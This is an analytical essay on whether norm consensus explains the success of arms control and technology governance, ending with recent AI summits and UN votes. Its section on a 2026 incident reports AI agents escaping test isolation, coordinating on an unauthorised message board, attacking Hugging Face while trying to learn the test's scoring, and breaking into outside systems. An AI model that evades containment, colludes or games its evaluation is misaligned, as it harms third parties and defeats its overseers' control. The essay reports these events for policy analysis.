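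The model also applies to exits. Suppose ten members have thresholds for leaving, again from 0 to 9. The member with threshold 0 leaves, and the others follow one by one until nobody is left. If the member with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nine members would stay. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty looks like the second outcome, since nobody has followed it so far. The five departures from the mine ban look more like a short cascade, but those governments faced the same threat and announced their plans within weeks of one another, so some of them might have left even if the others had stayed.

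A treaty can raise the number of members that must leave before another member gains by leaving. An imaginary country that exports refrigerators to nine other members of the ozone treaty would gain by leaving first if there were no trade limits, but under the treaty's limits it does better to stay until six of those nine have left.

### The experiment on committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a determined minority can overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random within a group and showed both the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. They saw only their own pair's answers. Every group soon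 settled on a single name.

The researchers then added people instructed to keep using a different name. In five groups this minority made up at most 21 per cent of the total, and it failed each time. By the last round, only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the minority made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the ordinary participants switched every time. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

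Twenty-five per cent is not far from Finnemore and Sikkink's third of all states, but it gives their estimate little support. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent figure to hold everywhere. Nobody in their experiment cared what the face was called, and participants gained by switching once enough of their partners used the new name. A government that gives up mines while its neighbour keeps them doesn't gain in this way.

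The participants in Centola and colleagues' experiment were also equals who met everyone else in their group at random, whereas states choose their allies and a few of them own most of the weapons. A quarter of the UN's 193 members is 49 states, and if those were the 49 smallest, their commitment would hardly affect the great powers' arsenals. Even 163 votes have not persuaded Russia or the United States to accept a treaty on autonomous weapons.

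### When restraint pays

After governments have joined an agreement, each may still gain by secretly breaking it. Game theorists study this problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For two states under an arms limit, cooperating means keeping to the limit and defecting means cheating. Each state's payoff in one period depends on what both of them do:

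- **T**, the temptation, is what a state gets if it cheats while the other keeps to the limit.
- **R**, the reward, is what each gets if both keep to the limit.
- **P**, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat.
- **S**, the "sucker's payoff", is what a state gets if it keeps to the limit while the other cheats.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. If the two states meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with P even though both prefer R.

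Repeated meetings change this, because if one state cheats today, the other may stop restraining itself tomorrow. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that δ can also stand for the chance that the two will meet again, which theorists call the "shadow of the future". Suppose each state keeps to the limit until the other cheats, and then cheats forever.

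A state that always keeps to the limit receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to the limit is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition is δ ≥ 2/4, or 0.5. If a new use for the weapon raises T to 9, the condition becomes δ ≥ 6/8, or 0.75. Two governments that valued next year's payoff at 60 per cent of this year's would have kept the original agreement but would break it now, even though neither had changed its moral views.

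S does not appear in the condition because each state is certain that the other will start by cooperating. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres 2023) drops that assumption. A state that doubts its rival must also consider S, its payoff if it cooperates and the rival cheats. The table uses an S of −4, which is low enough that the two states cannot do better by taking turns to cheat than by both cooperating.

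| Situation | Lowest δ if T = 5 | Lowest δ if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the rival will start by cooperating | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90 per cent confident | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 50 per cent confident | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Certain, but a cheat goes unnoticed for five periods | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Verification helps in two ways. Inspectors who find nothing wrong can make each state more confident that the other is complying, which moves it up the table. They also shorten the time in which a cheat can collect T without consequences. If detection takes n periods, δⁿ rather than δ has to reach the threshold, which is why the figures in the last row are so high. Scientists took about five years to detect the illegal CFC-11. Nobody could inspect for violations of the biological weapons ban, so the Soviet Union had even less reason to fear future consequences.

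Condemnation can lower T if it causes the violator an immediate loss. Losing trade worth 4 would bring T from 9 back to 5, and the lowest δ back to 0.5. Lasting sanctions lower P, the payoff the violator receives afterwards. With T still at 9, cutting the violator's P from 1 to −1 reduces the lowest δ from 0.75 to 0.6. Condemnation that does the violator no harm changes neither T nor P, although it may still show other governments that the rule has support.

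Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, models what share of a large population must cooperate before cooperation spreads. In the model, each increase in the punishment for defecting lowers that share by less than the one before, and the share never reaches zero.

Retaliation in kind also works poorly as a penalty in a treaty with many members. If China breaks the ozone rules, Norway cannot usefully respond by making CFCs. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* lists the number of players as one of the main influences on cooperation between states, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses the ability to recognise who has cheated. Trade limits and the loss of voting rights have the advantage of falling mainly on the violator.

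Cooperation is also harder to sustain when states know when it will end. Both would cheat in the final period, since they would have no future cooperation to lose. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people mostly keep cooperating until the last few rounds. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If players commit to one way of playing instead of reconsidering at every step, three periods are enough to sustain cooperation when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed its end date in 1995.

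Even when states care enough about future payoffs to make cooperation possible, it is not guaranteed. If each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Agreement on a norm may matter most in this situation, because it gives governments a reason to expect restraint from one another. In laboratory games, Andres found that people who could talk beforehand cooperated more, although they still worried that they would cooperate and the other player would cheat.

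### What keeps an agreement going

Regular review lets governments reassure one another repeatedly and change rules that no longer fit the evidence. The gene-splicing rules kept scientists' support partly because officials relaxed them as the risks turned out to be smaller than expected. Members of the Montreal Protocol used their reviews to tighten its rules. Reviews are less useful when they cannot change anything, and the last three review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have mainly publicized disagreements among its members.

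Review works better when members accept the same facts. The ozone treaty's panels include engineers from the companies that use the chemicals, so industry helped produce the findings it later had to accept. Russia accepted the ban on chemical weapons but disputed the evidence that Syria had used them, and that was enough to protect Assad from the Security Council.

Visible benefits also keep governments in an agreement, especially governments that care little about the norm. China and India joined the ozone treaty after richer countries offered to pay, and Lebanon can expect help clearing its mines. Support won this way lasts only as long as the benefits do, so the smaller ozone fund is a risk.

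Violations do less damage when someone responds to them, and the response need not be severe. China's government closed illegal foam factories after foreign scientists embarrassed it. Sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, but they showed other countries that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty brings economic penalties.

### What breaks it

The mine ban lost members because Russia had never joined. Russia's neighbours expected that, if war came, it would use mines while they had none, and trust among the treaty's members could not change that. Treaties with few outsiders have less of this problem. The ozone treaty also made staying out expensive.

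A higher T can undo an agreement that nobody has argued against. American encryption controls lost support once software companies risked losing foreign customers. If the reports from Ukraine are right, drones have made tear gas useful to soldiers again. Safer editing techniques may also raise T for companies that want to sell edited embryos.

Some governments lose faith because they think others have not kept their side of a bargain. After the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept to the limits at first and then abandoned them in stages, which is fairly close to the conditional strategies that game theorists study. Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers are not disarming, but none has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty over it. A broken promise seems to matter more when the government it hurts has an attractive alternative.

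When violations go unpunished, governments learn what they can get away with. In 1988 Iraq admitted using poison gas, after years of facing few consequences for it. But its attacks also pushed other countries to negotiate a stricter treaty, so a failure to punish one violator doesn't always mean that countries are abandoning the norm.

New technology can fall outside existing definitions. Project Ploughshares points out that the idea of a "weapon" is hard to apply to software, which has military and civilian uses and no physical form. American officials had this problem with encryption programs printed in books, and negotiators now have it with drones that a software update can make autonomous. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoided much of the problem by defining chemical weapons by their intended use, but this means inspectors have to judge intentions.

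Repeated vetoes can discredit a negotiating forum. Supporters of the mine ban moved to a separate forum and proceeded without the largest military powers. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons outvoted Russia, which then withheld funding. Leaving a forum and outvoting a member both have drawbacks, but so does waiting for consensus if armies are buying the weapon in the meantime.

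The table groups these mechanisms by case.

| Case | What built agreement | What has kept it | What has weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | A bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states | Inspections, alliances and sanctions | Stalled disarmament; attacks on Iran |
| Nuclear tests | Protests over fallout; the narrower 1963 treaty | Monitoring; fear that rivals would test too | Accusations of small tests that nobody can settle |
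| Chemical weapons | Gas attacks; the 1925 protocol | Inspectors and majority votes | Weakly punished attacks; new uses for tear gas |
| Biological weapons | The 1925 protocol; American renunciation in 1969 | Moral revulsion; regular meetings | Little open dissent, despite secret Soviet cheating |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Campaigners; governments that moved early | Stigma, public reporting and help with clearance | The threat from Russia, a non-member |
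| Gene splicing | An expert community | Funding rules that changed with the evidence | Nothing serious; most limits ended as planned |
| Embryo editing | Expert warnings; the birth of edited children | Criminal law; doubts about safety | Better techniques; commercial interest |
| Encryption exports | Officials' talks with a few researchers | Low commercial demand | Rising demand; distrust of officials |
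| Ozone-depleting chemicals | An expert community; the ozone hole; a partial first treaty | Reviews, aid and trade limits | Disputes over money and exempt uses |
| Autonomous weapons | Campaigners; a UN investigator's report | Regular expert talks | Wartime value; blurred definitions; vetoes |

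## Is consensus a cause of success or a by-product of it?

Governments readily condemn weapons they do not want. If most agreements arise this way, consensus accompanies restraint without causing it, and campaigns and reviews matter less than their supporters think. Political scientists have supported this view with treaty records, game theory and opinion surveys, and some of their evidence is hard to rebut.

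### Treaties that ask for little

By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic change. They thought consultation and technical help worked better than sanctions.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the record of compliance but not the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She decides that rehearsals are useless because both orchestras make few mistakes, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those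 they would be tempted to break.

A treaty's *depth* here means how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need harsher penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In one example, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent can sustain a 5 per cent cut if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation lasted forever, they could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

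Several well-known arms treaties were shallow by this measure. The first SALT agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and let the Soviets finish those they had started. SALT II would have allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was deeper, and its members cheated more. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

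Downs and colleagues also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, partly because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. The timing is weak evidence, since companies that expect a ban have good reason to cut emissions early. The protocol also became far stricter over time, and its trade limits penalised countries that stayed out. This supports their theory that deep cooperation needs enforcement more than it supports their view that the protocol was shallow.

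The mine ban looks like a better counterexample, because governments destroyed millions of mines even though they faced no penalty for keeping them. But most of these governments saw little use for mines at the time. When five of them wanted mines again, they left the treaty, roughly as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

### When inspectors see too much

Two governments may both want a limit and still fail to agree on one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that because arming is expensive, rivals should prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power and saves them money. A state could ease fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn where its defences are weak.

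In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state is better off complying. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

Suppose the state that might arm would lose a deal worth 10 to it if its cheating came to light. A new weapon would be worth 20, and each attempt to build one costs 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. An attempt brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 20 − 1, or 5. The state loses the deal if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and inspectors detect it. If τ is the chance that inspectors detect a failed attempt, the expected loss is 10 × (0.3 + 0.7τ), and cheating is no longer worthwhile once τ reaches about 0.29. If the state's engineers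 improve and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, τ has to reach 0.8.

Suppose that inspections thorough enough to raise τ above 0.6 would also show the other side how to destroy the state's air force. With the slower engineers, a deal is possible at any τ between 0.29 and 0.6. With the faster ones, no deal is possible, even though neither government has changed its mind about whether the weapon is wrong.

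Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

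Between the world wars, governments limited battleships because spies could easily see them being built. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had and that France would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem once, in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories. They later devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

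Neither superpower thought owning such missiles was wrong in itself, so disarmament does not require consensus on a norm. But a norm could still help within Coe and Vaynman's model. If condemnation and lost trade raised the penalty for exposure from 10 to 15, a τ of 0.2 would be enough to deter even the state with the faster engineers, and that state could safely accept inspections. The model also assumes that both governments would gain from a deal, and a norm may be part of why they want one.

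### Powerful weapons without a substitute

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) looked for precedents for limits on AI and found "no clear example" of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready military substitute.

They consider three apparent exceptions:

- **The Biological Weapons Convention.** The major powers already had nuclear weapons, which British analysts thought left biological weapons with a negligible additional deterrent effect.
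- **The Outer Space Treaty of 1967.** The superpowers promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit after they had largely lost interest in doing so. The treaty restricted deployment, which is easier to observe and reverse than development.
- **The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.** It limited defences that did not work well. The United States withdrew once better ones seemed possible.

Trager had earlier given a similar reason for the difference between the chemical and biological conventions. Governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield, so they had more reason to insist on inspectors. This is plausible, but the Soviet refusal to accept inspectors in 1972 probably explains at least as much.

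The claim about substitutes is useful but hard to refute. Almost every weapon has some substitute, and the claim's defenders can always say that an exception is unclear or that the weapon was not powerful. The Washington Naval Treaty is nearly an exception, since battleships were central to naval power and the limits held back competition in them until the mid-1930s. But the treaty let each navy keep a fleet, and governments kept spending on other arms. China's halt to declared nuclear tests is another possible exception, because simulations are a poorer substitute for a country with so few past tests.

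The Soviet biological programme is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If nuclear weapons were such a good substitute, the Soviet Union had little reason to prepare for germ warfare on such a scale. Its generals evidently saw a use for biological weapons that British analysts did not. Low usefulness may therefore explain why the United States gave up these weapons, but it cannot explain why the Soviet Union promised to give them up and then built more.

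### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of global health law, published a review that combined statistical studies of treaties' effects. A researcher on the team told Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work* that the team had searched about 24,000 records. They found 224 relevant studies, and about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

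In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed likely to help treaties in those five fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

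These results support Downs and colleagues on enforcement, but they are weak evidence that security treaties fail. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may lack enough rigorous studies. An average for a whole field can also hide a treaty that works. Fuhrmann and Lupu, for example, found that the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons. The finding on transparency is surprising given the experience with chemical weapons, but requiring states to file reports on human rights has little in common with having inspectors watch workers destroy nerve gas.

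Studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact at signing than at ratification or entry into force, which seems to favour Vermeer's claim. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments influence one another during negotiations, before the legal duties begin. But a government that has already decided to change its conduct may sign a treaty at about the same time, and a statistician could then mistake the decision for an effect of the treaty.

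The team also found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums had weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators dilute a text until everyone can accept it. If so, governments can gain wider agreement by dropping the terms that would have made it useful, as they nearly did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's final document in 2026.

### Would the public object to using a nuclear weapon?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, attributes this partly to a *nuclear taboo*, a shared belief that using one first is unacceptable. She studied American decisions from 1945 to the 1991 Gulf War and argued that officials gradually stopped treating the bomb as just another weapon. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that one can test for a taboo by checking whether people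 give it up easily when the costs and benefits of breaking it change.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino applied that test to the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents imagined that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. The two attacks would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. That share rose to about two-fifths when the conventional attack's chance fell to 70 per cent, and to just over half at 45 per cent. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons worried about setting a precedent and did not object on moral grounds, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011).

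Sagan and Valentino later gave survey respondents a hypothetical war with Iran that posed a choice like President Harry Truman's in 1945. A small majority preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians to an invasion that would cost 20,000 American lives. Researchers who have used versions of this scenario since 2019 report in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) that answers depend heavily on context and on the individual. In experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack. But none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

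Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence impressive but contested, and the theory behind it problematic. Tannenwald's argument also concerned officials more than voters. Lawyers, Guns & Money pointed out that almost nobody in Washington seriously proposed a nuclear attack on Iran in 2011, whereas some policymakers had favoured preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier.

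The surveys are good evidence that many Americans do not hold a taboo in the strict sense, and that public opinion might not restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about what presidents and generals think. Respondents who worried about precedent may have supported the norm without thinking nuclear weapons uniquely immoral. They reasoned much like a state that cooperates because it expects others to copy its conduct.

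Even a norm with such shallow public support may survive. Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz argued in 2022 that norms rarely die, because most belong to a wider set of norms that supports them, and states usually modify or replace a norm instead of abandoning it. Lithuania, for example, gave up the mine ban but returned to older rules that protect civilians. If Percy and Sandholtz are right, a norm's survival is weak evidence that it works. Consensus is also harder to test as a cause, because researchers have few chances to see what happens after a norm disappears.

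### Comparing the cases

The table compares agreement with other possible explanations for the success or failure of governance. The first column of judgments covers agreement among those able to break the norm, and all the entries are approximate.

| Case | Agreement | Verification | Usefulness of the technology | Substitutes | Major powers' interest in the limit | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
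| Spread of nuclear weapons | Wide on non-possession, weak on disarmament | Strong for non-nuclear members | Very high | An ally's protection | High | Nine nuclear states, none new since 2006 |
| Nuclear tests | Wide, without a treaty in force | Good except for small blasts | High for new designs | Simulation, mainly for states with data | High for the United States, mixed for others | Only North Korea known to have tested since 1998 |
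| Chemical weapons | Very wide | Strong at declared sites | Low against protected troops | Conventional weapons | High, but weak when allies cheat | Declared stocks destroyed, repeated use |
| Biological weapons | Very wide in public | None | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | Moderate | Large secret Soviet programme, little known use |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Wide, without the largest military powers | Public reporting | High for defending territory | Partial | Low | Less use for years, production now returning |
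| Gene splicing | Wide | Little at first, then funders' rules | High for research | Safer experiments | Low | No clear breach of the pause |
| Embryo editing | Wide for now | Little | Low at present | Embryo screening | Low | Three known births |
| Encryption exports | Limited, and absent in industry | Export licences | High and rising | Foreign and free software | High for the United States only | Slow spread, then most limits dropped |
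| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Partial at first, later very wide | Reports and air measurements | High | Developed during the phase-out | High | 99.5 per cent phased out |
| Autonomous weapons | Wide on human control, weak on a ban | None | High and rising | Piloted drones, unless jammed | Low | Development continues |

The bans on chemical and biological weapons are the best pair for separating the effects of agreement and verification, because governments condemned both weapons almost equally but gave only the chemical convention inspectors. The difference in how governments behaved under the two bans therefore cannot come from agreement, but it may not come from inspections alone, because biological weapons are also harder to find.

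The 1995 talks on blinding lasers and landmines used the same voting rule, so comparing them separates the effect of a weapon's military usefulness from the effect of the rule. The comparison favours the view that consensus is a by-product, because military need determined where governments could agree.

The best evidence that a norm influences conduct comes from states that showed restraint without having accepted a treaty requiring it, such as India on nuclear tests and, for years, the United States on landmines. Self-interest explains part of this restraint, but India's interests include avoiding penalties that the norm makes more likely.

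Other comparisons are much less informative. Gene splicing and embryo editing differ in much more than the ethical questions they raise. Demand for encryption rose as support for the controls fell. The ozone treaty's members gained substitutes, aid and confidence in the science as consensus grew. Even with data on many more countries, it would be hard to separate the effect of the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons from the effects of inspectors, alliances and sanctions.

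### The proposals nobody remembers

Most of these cases are famous because governments reached an agreement. Scholars have less reason to study bans that nobody adopted or that soon lapsed, so the usual list of cases makes agreement look more effective than it is.

The Hague conference of 1899 gives a fairer sample because governments there simultaneously banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, bullets that expand in the body, and bombs dropped from balloons. The ban on expanding bullets has lasted, which on its own would suggest that early agreement works, but armies had other bullets to use. The gas ban failed in the First World War, though Price argues that it helped to create the later taboo on gas. The balloon ban was temporary, and several great powers refused to renew it in 1907, shortly before aircraft made bombing far more useful.

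Trager mentions other failures. In the twelfth century the Catholic Church tried to ban projectile weapons in wars between Christians. Between the world wars, Winston Churchill and others wanted international control of air power. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear technology under United Nations control, but the Soviet Union would not accept its inspections and penalties, despite wide alarm about the bomb.

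In 1964 the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without inspectors. Because the governments and the subject were much the same, this comparison is stronger evidence for the importance of verification than most of the famous cases are.

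Selection can also hide a norm's successes. If nobody proposes a weapon because everyone finds it repugnant, historians have no failed programme to study. Trager notes that scientists could not admit to working on biological weapons. Some may have chosen other careers for that reason, and no count of treaties or violations would include them.

### What consensus can and cannot do

Restraint is possible without consensus on a norm. The superpowers destroyed missiles that neither thought it was wrong to own, and American export controls slowed the spread of encryption for decades without foreign buyers' consent. Consensus also does not guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union publicly supported the ban on biological weapons while violating it.

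Consensus most clearly contributes to success when other people can see the conduct and a government has something to lose from their disapproval. Mines and nuclear tests meet both conditions better than secret laboratories do. Agreement can also make imperfect inspections good enough, because a smaller chance of detection will deter a state that expects severe consequences. This helps most when the technology's benefits are modest or a substitute is available.

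None of these cases clearly shows that agreement alone stopped a major power from acquiring a weapon it badly wanted. Roosevelt's refusal to use gas first comes close to showing that agreement alone can prevent a weapon's use, but American troops could attack Japanese bunkers with flamethrowers and explosives instead.

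## Consensus on norms for advanced AI

A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments first held a summit on the safety of these systems in November 2023, so the norms are far too new to test against a record as long as the century of gas warfare. But there are already many promises to compare with conduct. During 2026, *AI agents* (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of several organisations, and the companies that had made the promises had to decide what those promises meant.

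### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They added that developers had a strong responsibility to test their systems, but they prohibited nothing. A smaller group, without China, also supported government testing of new models before release.

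The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced something closer to a prohibition. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release any model they could not keep below that level. However, each company chose its own level, and no one could penalise it for changing its mind. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement.

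At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government objected that the text did not adequately address national security or how global governance would work in practice.

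A year later in New Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China and more than eighty others. It could do both because the declaration contained only voluntary initiatives. The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but the later texts covered catastrophic risk less.

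### The United Nations sets up a panel and a forum

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's forty members are to assess the evidence every year, much as the ozone treaty's experts do, but they do not work under a treaty.

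The United States opposed even this panel when the Assembly voted on it in February 2026. The American delegate registered a "strong objection", according to the United Nations. The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Most governments therefore want a common account of the facts, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, does not want this panel to provide it.

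The new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva in July 2026. In EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the European Union welcomed it as the first dedicated meeting on the subject for all UN members. The diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia who led the meeting published a summary in September. They found broad agreement in some areas, and the protection of children came up repeatedly. Their summary is weak evidence of consensus, though, because no government has to accept its wording. The second meeting, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects this to be difficult, since including every country makes the forum legitimate but substantial agreement harder to reach.

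### The agents' attack and the September meetings

Days after the Geneva meeting, OpenAI lost control of agents whose hacking skills it was testing. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

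On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026), but did not say what the thresholds should be.

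The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the joint statement calling for binding safety measures on frontier AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, the proposal is far from a tipping point, because it has the support of about a third of the roughly sixty governments it would need and none of the critical ones.

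Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the Security Council's 23 September meeting as its first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI puts dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise within reach of more people. Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had been blunter in the Council a year earlier, when he rejected "centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

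China's delegation asked for restrictions and close cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position helped certain powers keep their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). It is hard to know how much weight to give China's position, because a country that is behind gains if the leader has to slow down, and because China had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement, which asked for much the same things.

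Governments outside the leading group had other worries. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. South Korea's president proposed a global hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI development but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

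### What the vote of 25 November was about

Two months later, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian media report 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and China, India and Brazil voted for it.

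The draft's text supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), also called for wider access for developing countries and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. The European Union, which had praised the Global Dialogue in July, voted against. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed its substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The American delegate complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

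Dmitry Chumakov, the Russian diplomat who promoted the draft, dismissed the procedural arguments as tricks to delay important decisions. Western governments may well have disliked the passages on monopoly and access, but they were not alone in worrying about procedure. Mexico, which voted in favour, also asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries need to take part in the next Dialogue.

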